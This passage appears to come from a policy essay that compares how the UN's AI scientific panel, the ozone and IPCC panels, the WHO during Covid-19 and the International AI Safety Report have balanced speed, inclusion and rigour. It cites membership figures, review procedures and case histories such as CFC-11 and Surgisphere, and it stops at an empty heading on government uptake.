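The UN filled its AI panel much faster, partly because governments voted on a complete list of names. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and governments could also nominate candidates. Several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed the more than 2,600 applications. According to the UN, the criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, balance by region and gender, and inclusion of candidates from developing countries. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly.

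The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, with no more than two people of any nationality. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara's (2026) article for the UN's Washington office. Seats are not proportional to population. Europe has about a tenth of the world's people but 12 of the 40 seats, or 30%, by the count in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), which includes Russia and Turkey in Europe.

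The General Assembly created the panel by consensus and, six months later, approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and the European allies of the United States voted in favour. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed. The panel only assesses research and cannot dictate anything, but its reports go to a UN meeting on AI governance, so a government that wants no UN role in the subject has a reason to object at this stage.

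### Did balance cost expertise?

Critics say such rules exclude stronger candidates. A direct test would compare the reviewers' scores for the 40 members with those of the rejected applicants. Without the scores, the number of applicants gives some indication. There were about 65 for each seat, so even if only one in ten was fully qualified (an invented figure), the UN had 260 good candidates. With that many to choose from, a rule about balance lowers the standard of the members very little, unless the necessary knowledge is concentrated in a few countries.

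The United States and China have most of the computing power for the most advanced AI models, and the panel's limit of two members per country probably excluded people with rare experience of building and securing such systems. The two American members are Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a linguist retired from the University of Colorado. Critics could reasonably ask whether the panel has enough people who have recently worked at a leading AI developer.

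But the nationality limit does not exclude all such people. Oweke counts four members at large American technology firms, and they must be citizens of other countries, since both Americans on the panel come from universities. The panel's mandate also includes the social, economic and linguistic effects of AI, which a linguist or an economist may understand better than an engineer at a leading company. The limit could therefore plausibly reduce the panel's expertise on the security and inner workings of the newest models, but there is no good evidence that it does so across the panel's whole subject. The panel can also consult outside experts, who do not count towards the limit.

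### When inclusion makes an assessment more accurate

People from different places notice different errors. India's government, for example, questioned the false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers before the IPCC published it, but the warning could only help if the authors acted on it.

Language has a similar effect in assessments of AI, because models are less safe in languages with little training data, such as Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. If a hospital used a model to translate medicine instructions into Tigrinya, a translation that dropped the word "not" could harm a patient, and a doctor who cannot read Tigrinya would not notice the mistake.

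An average score can hide the problem. In this invented example, a test has 10,000 medical sentences, of which 100 are in Tigrinya. The model translates 98% of the others correctly but only 70% of the Tigrinya ones:

overall score = (9,900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.70) / 10,000 = 97.7%

Leaving out Tigrinya would raise the score by only 0.3 percentage points, although nearly a third of the Tigrinya translations are wrong. An assessor who speaks Tigrinya, or works with patients who do, is more likely to ask for separate results for it and can judge which mistakes are dangerous. If the test contains no Tigrinya, that assessor can at least prevent a general claim that the model translates medical instructions safely.

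Inclusion can also lead to new research. Hughes notes that IPCC authors sometimes find a gap in the literature and publish papers together in time for the final report. These papers give the assessment better evidence about neglected regions, but the authors would then be judging their own work, so someone else on the team should assess it.

### Breadth and depth

Adding a subject leaves fewer authors and pages for the others. The seventh assessment will be the IPCC's first to have chapters on climate finance and on irreversible harm from climate change, both important to developing countries. Yet it has only 664 experts, down from 829 for the fifth assessment. Unless each expert does more, some older subjects will get less attention.

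The UN's list of possible subjects for its AI panel includes safety, open models, human oversight, human rights, and the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI. If the panel's 40 members were divided equally among these ten subjects, each subject would have four people, too few to include someone from each of the UN's five regions. The panel therefore couldn't be regionally balanced on every subject, even if its membership as a whole was. By comparison, the IPCC chose 97 experts for its report on cities alone.

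Working groups with outside experts could add depth and balance on a subject. But they take time to recruit and coordinate, and panel members would still have to check their results and fit them into one report. A narrower report would leave more time for each subject, but the panel would first have to decide whose concerns to postpone.

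## How other scientific bodies have handled urgent questions

Governments can narrow an assessment by asking about a single problem and setting a date for the answer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, do this regularly. Governments made a similar request to the IPCC at the Paris climate conference in 2015. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) had to answer urgent questions without such preparation, and it answered one too slowly and another too quickly.

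### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol has three standing expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers industrial uses and substitutes, and the third covers environmental effects. The science panel publishes a full assessment every four years. According to the timetable from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), author teams for the 2026 edition formed early in 2025. Outside experts reviewed two drafts, the authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026, and the full report is due on 31 December.

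Between these assessments, governments can ask for shorter reports. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) examined emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Its only authors were two lead authors and the panel's four co-chairs. It updated a report from the year before, so the team did not have to start from nothing. But in November 2026, reported emissions of HFC-23 still did not match the amounts in the atmosphere, and governments asked the panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

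### How scientists noticed the missing CFC-11

The panels' best-known urgent case concerns CFC-11, a gas once used mainly in insulating foam and refrigeration equipment. The Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, but the amount left in them, known as the bank, should shrink every year, and so should emissions.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had instead gone up. The reasoning starts from a simple balance. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 2% of the world's CFC-11 each year, so with no emissions the concentration would fall by about 2% a year. If it falls more slowly, new emissions must be making up the difference:

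emissions (% of the gas in the air) = % destroyed − % net fall

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 0.8% a year, which implies annual emissions of about 1.2% of the amount in the atmosphere. From 2014 to 2018 it fell by 0.5% a year, which implies 1.5%, so emissions had risen by about a quarter. The team's model, which covered 2014 to 2016, also gave an increase of 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000 tonnes.

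A change in the winds could also slow the fall in CFC-11 by altering how much of it reaches the upper atmosphere. The researchers tested this with three-dimensional models and concluded that winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%. After 2012, air reaching the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to carry extra CFC-11 together with industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

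The journal received the paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise. Most of that delay arose because scientists need several years of measurements to tell a trend from ordinary variation. Changing the panels' procedures would not have shortened the delay much.

### From the request to the final report

Governments met in Quito in November 2018, six months after the paper appeared. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, they asked the science panel for a preliminary report by the following summer, an update that autumn and a final report in 2020. They also asked the technology panel to investigate, in two stages, where the gas might be coming from, and countries with relevant data to submit it by 1 March 2019. Meanwhile, the regular 2018 assessment added measurements from a second, independent network, which confirmed the increase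 but indicated it was somewhat smaller, at about 10,000 tonnes a year.

Both panels presented preliminary findings in Bangkok in July 2019, eight months after the request. By then, researchers had used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 July 2019* (2019) reports that China's delegate maintained that the country's foam makers were not using CFC-11 and invited the panels' experts to visit its plants.

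The technology panel finished in time for the November 2019 meeting. Its task force had 22 members, nine of them from developing countries. They calculated how much CFC-11 could be leaking from old foam and equipment, and found that no plausible leakage scenario explained the measurements. They then examined 22 ways of making the gas. They estimated that new production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, mostly for insulating foam, would account for the emissions.

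At the same meeting, the science panel presented new measurements suggesting that emissions were already falling. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*, the presenters told governments that these results were unpublished and that the panel had not assessed them. Governments therefore heard about the results more than a year before the final report, and knew how much confidence to place in them.

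The final *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) had 11 authors, including a Chinese and a South Korean scientist who worked on the measurements. Independent scientists reviewed it twice. It was due in late 2020, but the authors asked for more time to include two papers that came out in February 2021. It appeared that April, 29 months after the original request for the report. Emissions had fallen by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the increase. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide, and that of the Antarctic ozone hole by up to 3.1 years.

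The Ozone Secretariat credits the fall in emissions to the "swift response of the parties". The final report is unlikely to have contributed much, because emissions fell two years before it appeared. The original paper, the publicity it received and Chinese enforcement are more likely causes. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also surveyed Chinese foam companies. Its *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85% of them confirmed using CFC-11, a far larger problem than official enforcement data suggested. The panels contributed by ruling out innocent explanations, which made the finding harder to dispute.

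### What the ozone panels missed

Earlier assessments had projected that the fall in CFC-11 would speed up after 2002 as the bank emptied. It did not, and this mismatch had lasted a decade before emissions rose. The panels also could not locate the source of all the extra gas. Eastern China accounted for about 60% (±40 percentage points) of the increase, and much of Africa, South America and Asia has no monitoring stations that could locate the rest. In November 2026, governments again discussed adding stations and again failed to agree.

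An older estimate, from the 1990s, may have done more damage. The Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. This exemption relied on the technology panel's estimate that well-run plants would lose about 0.5% of these chemicals, and on an expectation that their use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that their use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and puts typical losses at 3.6%. If losses continue at that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it would with losses of 0.5%.

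The seven-year figure is a projection that depends on how much industry produces over the coming decades. But even the low end of the range, six years, is several times the worldwide delay caused by the illicit CFC-11. The panels respond well when governments ask about something new and alarming, but an old assumption can stay in use for decades if nobody asks about it.

### The IPCC's report on 1.5°C

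In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, a goal that small island states in particular had demanded. Few studies had compared the effects of 1.5°C with those of 2°C, so governments invited the IPCC to report on the question in 2018. The IPCC accepted in April 2016, held a scoping meeting in August and agreed an outline in October. Its member governments approved the report's summary in Incheon, South Korea, on 6 October 2018.

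| | Report on 1.5°C (2018) | Physical science volume (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping meeting to approval | 26 months | 51 months |
| Evidence cut-off to approval | Under 5 months | 6 months |
| Authors and review editors | 91 | 234 |
| References | Over 6,000 | Over 14,000 |
| Review comments | 42,001 | 78,007 |
| Comments per author or editor | 462 | 333 |

The pandemic accounts for a few of the extra months in 2021, but the special report would have been much faster anyway. It addressed one question in five chapters, to a deadline governments had set in advance. The IPCC saved time by covering less, while keeping both rounds of review on the chapters, government comments on the summary, and line-by-line approval. The faster pace also meant a heavier load of comments for the authors.

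The deadline also forced scientists who wanted their results included to produce them quickly, and modelling teams set up experiments specifically for the report. As a result, the report relied on many new papers whose findings other teams had not yet had time to repeat.

The longer 2021 volume provides a partial check on the special report's estimate of the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The special report put it at 580 billion tonnes from the start of 2018, and the 2021 volume put it at 500 billion from the start of 2020. The world emitted roughly 80 billion tonnes in the two years between, so the estimates agree almost exactly. Some of the same scientists worked on both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

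The report was unusually influential. It found that in pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 to 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The following June, the United Kingdom adopted a net-zero target for 2050, on advice that drew on the report, and governments repeated the 45% figure in their 2021 agreement in Glasgow. But two months after the session in Incheon, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report, although they had let its summary pass by consensus.

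Many campaigners and newspapers also misread the figure for 2030 as a warning that the world had 12 years left to prevent catastrophe. The report gives no such deadline, and the harm it describes grows with each increment of warming. More review would probably not have prevented this misreading, but a sentence in the summary about what the date did not mean might have helped.

### The WHO and airborne transmission

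On 28 March 2020 the WHO said on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed the virus spread mainly by touch and in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, so it advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. If the virus also floated in much smaller particles, or aerosols, distance would not be enough in a stuffy room, and people would need ventilation and better masks.

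In a scientific brief the next day, the WHO noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. This was weak evidence that airborne transmission was not occurring, because contact tracers mostly find infections between people who were close together and cannot tell whether a droplet or an aerosol carried the virus.

Evidence for aerosols was accumulating at the same time. On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington, one of them with symptoms. Of the other 60, 52 fell ill and two people died, a pattern that droplets and shared surfaces could not easily explain. In July the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal to health authorities, supported by 239 scientists. Three days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out aerosol transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, and called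 for more research. It changed its public advice in stages during 2021 but did not plainly use the word "airborne" until that December, 21 months after denying that the virus was airborne. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, later said that the organisation should have done this much earlier.

The WHO's infection-control specialists wanted direct proof of airborne transmission, such as infectious virus recovered from the air. Critics pointed out that the specialists had never asked for equally direct proof that droplets were the main route. This uneven standard therefore did more to preserve the older droplet theory than to protect the public from error.

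The WHO also failed to separate the question of whether aerosols carried the virus from the question of which precautions to recommend. In March 2020, aerosol transmission would have merited low or medium confidence. Even a modest chance that aerosols mattered was enough to recommend opening windows, because ventilation is inexpensive and people can stop if it proves unnecessary. Recommending respirators for all health workers was a harder decision, because hospitals were already short of them.

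### Surgisphere and the hydroxychloroquine trial

The WHO made its other mistake within days of a study's publication. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals. In the study's data, patients given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder was one of the study's four authors. On 25 May the WHO announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of possible treatments. Some national regulators halted other trials.

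Outside researchers soon noticed that the study reported more Covid-19 deaths in its Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. More than 100 scientists and doctors signed an open letter asking to see the data, and Surgisphere would not give the full dataset to independent auditors. The other three authors retracted the study on 4 June, 13 days after it appeared. The WHO had resumed the arm the day before, after a committee examined deaths in the trial itself and found no reason to stop.

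Stopping for a few days was defensible, because a pause is reversible and, if the drug had been killing patients, more would have died with each day of delay. But the evidence that prompted the pause was weak. Although the study had passed peer review at a famous journal, nobody independent had seen the data, and comparing the death counts with official figures would have exposed the problem quickly. The WHO also had a better source of evidence in its own randomised trial, which assigned patients to treatments by chance, so differences in who received the drug could not distort the result as they can in hospital records.

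RECOVERY, a large British trial, settled the question soon afterwards. Of the 1,561 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed no sign of a benefit, and the WHO ended the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own trial in the summer. The *Lancet* study's negative conclusions about the drug were partly right, but its data were worthless as evidence for them.

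### Living guidelines

In September 2020 the WHO began publishing its advice on Covid-19 drugs as a living guideline, which a standing team revises whenever important results arrive. Guidelines go further than assessments because they recommend treatments, but an assessment body could use much of the same procedure.

Staff search for new trials every day. An update begins when a result seems likely to change a recommendation, so most new papers do not trigger one. A separate team combines the new trial with the earlier ones and grades how certain the evidence is. A panel of clinicians, researchers and former patients, who have declared their interests, meets online to agree a recommendation. Outside reviewers and a WHO committee check the text before publication. Recruiting the panel, agreeing the methods and deciding which outcomes matter in advance saves time.

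The first edition recommended corticosteroids, cheap anti-inflammatory drugs, for patients with severe Covid-19. Work on it began on 22 June 2020, prompted by the RECOVERY trial's results, and the WHO published it on 2 September, 72 days later. The next update took 36 days. The Solidarity trial posted its results for the antiviral drug remdesivir on 15 October, before peer review, and the WHO advised against the drug on 20 November. In April 2022 the WHO reversed part of that advice and suggested remdesivir for patients with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care, because a newer trial had shown a benefit.

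Changes in the virus could also make a recommendation obsolete. In 2021 the WHO recommended a pair of laboratory-made antibodies for some patients. A year later it advised strongly against them, because laboratory tests showed that they barely worked against the omicron variant. The original trials were not mistaken, but they had tested the antibodies against earlier variants that hardly anyone was still catching.

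Most of the expense of keeping a guideline up to date is staff and experts' time, and it continues even when no new trial changes the advice. Australia's national team updated its Covid-19 guidelines as often as every week, but stopped when its temporary funding ended. If updates stop without a clear notice, such a guideline is more dangerous than an ordinary one, because readers assume that it is current. Frequent meetings at short notice may also exclude experts whose employers will not release them.

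### When speed cost little rigour

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. People remember CFC-11 because emissions fell, and Surgisphere because the study was publicly discredited. The list would not include a hurried report with a modest error that no one noticed, or a slow report that prevented a mistake without attracting attention. The cases therefore cannot establish how often speed does harm, but they suggest four conditions that limit the damage. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

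A standing body saves the months a new one spends recruiting experts and setting rules. The ozone panels and the IPCC already had both when governments wrote to them. AI now has two continuing assessments, which makes rapid work possible, though neither has decades of practice. The WHO was also a standing body, but its established experts were slow to give up a theory they had long taught. An AI body that answers urgent questions with the same few people each time could become similarly slow to revise its views, so it should bring in at least one reviewer from outside that group.

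It is easy to write narrow questions about AI that resemble the request about CFC-11, such as whether the newest models can help a novice make a particular kind of weapon. However, the ozone panels could focus on one gas because governments had already agreed which gases to ban and by when. Nobody has settled comparable limits for AI, so officials may disagree about how to act on even a precise answer. Narrow requests also leave old assumptions unexamined, as happened with the estimate for chemical ingredients. A body could reserve some time each year to recheck the claims that most of its other findings depend on.

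AI falls furthest short on shared measurements. Two independent networks measure CFC-11, compare their instruments regularly and differ by only about 0.5%. A station on an island downwind can detect a factory's emissions even if the factory falsifies its records. AI evaluators, by contrast, use different tasks and can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows. Much AI evidence is therefore more like the Surgisphere data, with impressive figures coming from a private source that reviewers cannot inspect. Before relying on such figures, an assessor in a hurry should identify a public record that could contradict them and check it.

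A procedure for correction would be the easiest condition to copy. The remdesivir update took 36 days, about a third of METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, so a similar process could keep up with the technology. Deciding what should trigger an update is harder. Medical researchers announce their plans for randomised trials in advance and report on a known question, whereas AI developers release models when they choose and test them in different ways. If every release triggered an update, new releases would arrive before staff could finish one. A workable rule might require an update only when a new result would change the confidence level of a main finding, or when the systems behind that finding are no longer the ones people use. The second criterion would have prompted an update in the case of the antibodies.

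## The International AI Safety Report: annual reports with shorter updates

The International AI Safety Report responds to new evidence with a full edition about once a year and, since October 2025, with shorter reports called Key Updates. Governments nominate a panel that comments on the drafts, but no government can veto a sentence, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say. This arrangement let the team finish its first report in six months, though it gives governments less reason to feel committed to the findings.

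### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The countries at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it and set up a secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In February 2024 the government published the report's procedures, which it described in a press release as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Under these procedures, one version was due by the middle of 2024 and a second by the end of the year.

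| Edition | Published | Production time | Experts | Countries on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 6 months from the summit | 75 | 30 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 8 months from the interim report | 96 | 30 |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 12 months, including planning | Over 100 | 29 |

The first full edition came out a month late, but in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out about nine weeks after that cut-off. The IPCC took six months over the same step for its 2021 volume on physical science, partly because governments had to approve the summary.

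In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first Key Update in October 2025, arguing that no single annual report could keep up with the field. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The updates were unevenly spaced. Readers went more than eight months without one, then received two updates and a full edition in about four months. By October, the evidence in the first edition was ten months old. The gap may have arisen because the team was still planning its next edition until July, but publishing one of the two updates in early summer would have kept the evidence more current.

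The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, lists only two Key Updates since January 2025. No others appear to have come out since the revision, and the team does not seem to have announced a date for a third edition. Bengio said in February 2026 that he was committed to supporting further reports, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the series has a permanent international home. By early December 2026, the evidence in the latest edition was a year old. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has kept doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate reported by METR, the newest systems can complete tasks about ten times as long as those the edition describes.

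### The chair, the writers and the panel

Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the writers and the exact wording. The chair also appoints senior advisers, who guide the writers. Each country invited to Bletchley Park may nominate one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as may the UN, the European Union and, later, the OECD. The panel meets at least twice while the writers prepare a report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still disagree may have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

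For the second edition, outside specialists read early drafts of the sections. The panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then reviewed a combined draft. The writers took up their comments "where appropriate". IPCC authors, by contrast, have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the exchange. The lighter procedure saves time but makes it harder for outsiders to find out which objections the writers rejected and why.

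It also gives one person a great deal of power. Bengio has campaigned for more attention to AI safety, so a sceptical minister might suspect that he picks writers who agree with him. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, he said that everyone is biased, himself included, and that a group is needed to catch claims its members could not defend, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

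That is a reasonable answer, but the chair also appoints the writers and advisers, so the safeguard depends on whether he chooses people who will disagree with him. He has done so to some extent. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

Bengio also told the summit that scientists advising policymakers should make only claims they are totally sure of. Following this rule literally would repeat the IPCC's 2007 decision to leave out the accelerating flow of the ice sheets. But the report does include uncertain evidence and describes how weak it is. The second edition contains four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to faster progress, which the team developed with the OECD.

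### A narrower scope

Bengio limited the series to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and focused it mainly on risks. A program that only sorts job applications is outside the scope, even if it discriminates. The procedures allow high-quality sources that have not been peer-reviewed.

Even with these limits, the first deadline left too little time to cover everything. In a note at the end of the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that the report left out many important issues or treated them only briefly. He wanted the next version to draw on more research and, in some cases, to be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were. He also promised more on AI's environmental effects and on the "AI divide" that keeps people in some countries from sharing equally in the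 technology's benefits.

The first full edition had 13 sections on particular risks, and the second has eight. Bengio and colleagues dropped the sections on the environment, the global divide in AI research, bias, market concentration, privacy and copyright, and added one on human autonomy. They now concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems.

Bengio says in the foreword that the change followed extensive consultation. He adds that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the UN's scientific panel can cover broader concerns. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of writers. But the UN panel's members began their term nine days after the second edition appeared, so at first the panel had nothing to offer on the subjects Bengio's team had dropped.

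Surprisingly, the report omits market concentration. In a Transformer interview from the day the report was published, Yoshua Bengio said he worried that companies could use AI to create monopolies and that politicians could use it to hold on to power. Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he said such issues receive less attention than they deserve.

Others at the summit in India disagreed about which risks deserve priority. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, said she stayed involved because it covered more than catastrophic risks. She argued that job losses, manipulation and a loss of control over one's own decisions could together damage democracy, even if each seemed manageable alone. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wanted governments in her region to begin with harms they already face, such as abusive AI-generated images, because she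 feared that politicians would lose interest in a discussion that seemed too theoretical. The second edition partly meets both concerns with sections on AI-generated content, manipulation, jobs and autonomy, but it offers little to a minister whose most urgent problem is biased software or privacy.

### Who gets to contribute

For the interim report, Bengio excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and consulted only a few civil society organisations. He then invited both groups to submit evidence, because companies had driven most of the recent progress and did much of the research on reducing risks. Fourteen companies and 19 civil society organisations reviewed the first full edition, and 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations reviewed the second. OpenAI became a reviewer only with the second edition. The writers gained expertise that was hard to find elsewhere, but they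 now have to judge comments from firms whose products they are assessing.

The choice of countries has changed much less. In 2026 the panel had members from 29 of the UN's 193 member states, all among the 30 countries invited to Bletchley Park in 2023. They include China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, so they account for a much larger share of the world's population than of its countries. But only three are in sub-Saharan Africa, and no other country has gained a seat since the series began. Some governments have also left their seats empty for a time. In July 2025 Australia and the Philippines had yet to name a member, according to the UK government's list of the panel, *International AI Safety Report*.

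The writers are a less international group than the panel. The second edition names 33 people as lead writers, chapter leads, core writers or members of the writing group. Only one of them, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, gives an affiliation outside Europe and North America, though some of the others may come from other regions. Panel members from Kenya or Chile mostly comment on text that people at northern institutions have drafted, after the chair has settled the scope.

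### The Irish dissent

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, used his right to record a differing view in the interim report. He found the tone "excessively negative" and thought it could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also considered the lack of human-rights assessments a significant omission.

Seoighe supported the project. Shortly before publication, he defended it in Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, saying it would be crucial to avoiding a last-minute rush to regulate. He stayed on the panel for the first full edition and described his role in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) as connecting the project with Ireland's AI experts.

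The full editions partly answer the complaint about tone. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), states that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, and that the report focuses on risks so that people can enjoy the benefits safely. This explains why most of the text is about harm, but readers would still have to judge passage by passage whether the wording is gloomier than the evidence justifies. The second edition covers human rights less fully than the first, because it no longer has sections on bias or privacy.

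Recording a dissent takes a few lines and need not delay the report. It also leaves the majority's text intact. In Berlin, by contrast, the governments that objected to the income groups had them removed from the summary. But neither full edition has a section for differing views. The panel may have had no disagreements left to record, or its members may have seen little point in recording them. The contributors to both editions write that they still disagree on some questions, and readers would learn more if they could see who disagreed and about what.

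### OpenAI's o3 and the evidence cut-off

Later in December 2024, after writing had stopped on the first full edition, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. It performed much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test of abstract reasoning, it scored at a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

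The results affected much of the report. Better programming could help people carry out cyberattacks, for example, and better scientific reasoning could help them develop biological weapons. The writers could have revised every affected section, but the panel and the other reviewers would have needed time to read the changes, and the report might have missed the Paris summit. But leaving the results out would have made a report on the latest AI look out of date when it was published.

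Bengio added a two-page note under his own name before the key findings. He described o3's results and said they probably came from inference scaling, which means using more computing power while working on each problem. This suggested that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well o3 handled practical, open-ended work, and that there was no evidence to confirm or rule out major new risks. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

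The note was quick to produce, and it kept a company's early results separate from evidence that the team had reviewed. Its main conclusion also held up more than eight months later, when the first Key Update attributed much of the year's progress to inference scaling and to new ways of training models to reason step by step.

But the chapters did not change, so an official who turned straight to the section on cyberattacks would have missed the warning. A note at the front works best when new results shift many findings in the same direction, as o3's did. If a late study had contradicted one finding, the writers would have had to mark the passage itself.

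### What a Key Update changed

The effect of the first Key Update is easiest to see in a single claim, about how much software work AI can do.

| Published | What the writers reported |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Some models can write short computer programs |
| January 2025 | Models can write computer programs, and sophisticated agents would be able to complete longer projects than current systems |
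| October 2025 | Agents succeed half the time on some tasks that take people over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier |
| February 2026 | Agents reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier |

The January 2025 edition described agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, as a direction in which companies were investing. By October, *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the length of the tasks agents completed had risen from 18 minutes to just over two hours in a year, which means it doubled roughly every four months. A government still relying on the January edition would have treated autonomous agents mainly as a future concern.

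The apparent drop from two hours in October to half an hour in February 2026 is probably due to the word "reliably". The October figure was for tasks on which agents succeed half the time, and if they have to succeed more often, they can manage only shorter tasks. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the second edition (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), mentions tasks of "multiple hours", so readers could find both this and the half-hour figure on the same day. Repeating the same measure in every edition, with the success rate beside it, would prevent this confusion.

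The October update also shows that a short report can be careful. It reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 41% to over 60% in less than a year, but it added evidence that models had memorised some of the problems. In one analysis, up to 35% of the text that models produced matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% on similar tests. On another test, designed to limit memorisation, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. These scores are now out of date, but the warning about memorisation still applies.

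Some findings did not need to change. Many people had begun to use AI at work, especially for programming, but overall employment and wages had hardly moved. The writers updated only the subjects where the evidence had shifted, so they did not have to redo the whole report.

The evidence in a Key Update is not necessarily much fresher at publication than that in a full edition. The October update's score for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, dated from August. The main benefit is that readers do not have to wait a year for the next report. The October update also had a smaller team, with 18 named writers. It lists the panel and the senior advisers but no reviewers from companies or civil society, whereas 33 such organisations had reviewed the January edition. This probably saved time but gave up some of the broader participation that Bengio had added after the interim report.

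### The United States and the second edition

The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition. In July 2025 the panel still had an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, but the second edition lists none. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

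The department did not explain why, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to the content. They may instead have been withdrawing from international work, since the United States left the IPCC in January 2026 and voted against the proposed members of the UN's AI panel the following month. Backing the report is a limited commitment, because the governments on its panel do not approve the text, and a disclaimer in the second edition states that the report does not necessarily represent their views.

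Bengio's team could publish without American support, whereas under the IPCC's consensus rule one government's refusal could have blocked the summary. The report still drew on American expertise, because many of its writers work at American universities and research organisations, and leading American AI companies reviewed the draft. The loss of American support is mainly political. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, which has the most computing power for AI, now has no official representative to do so.

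### Whether governments use it

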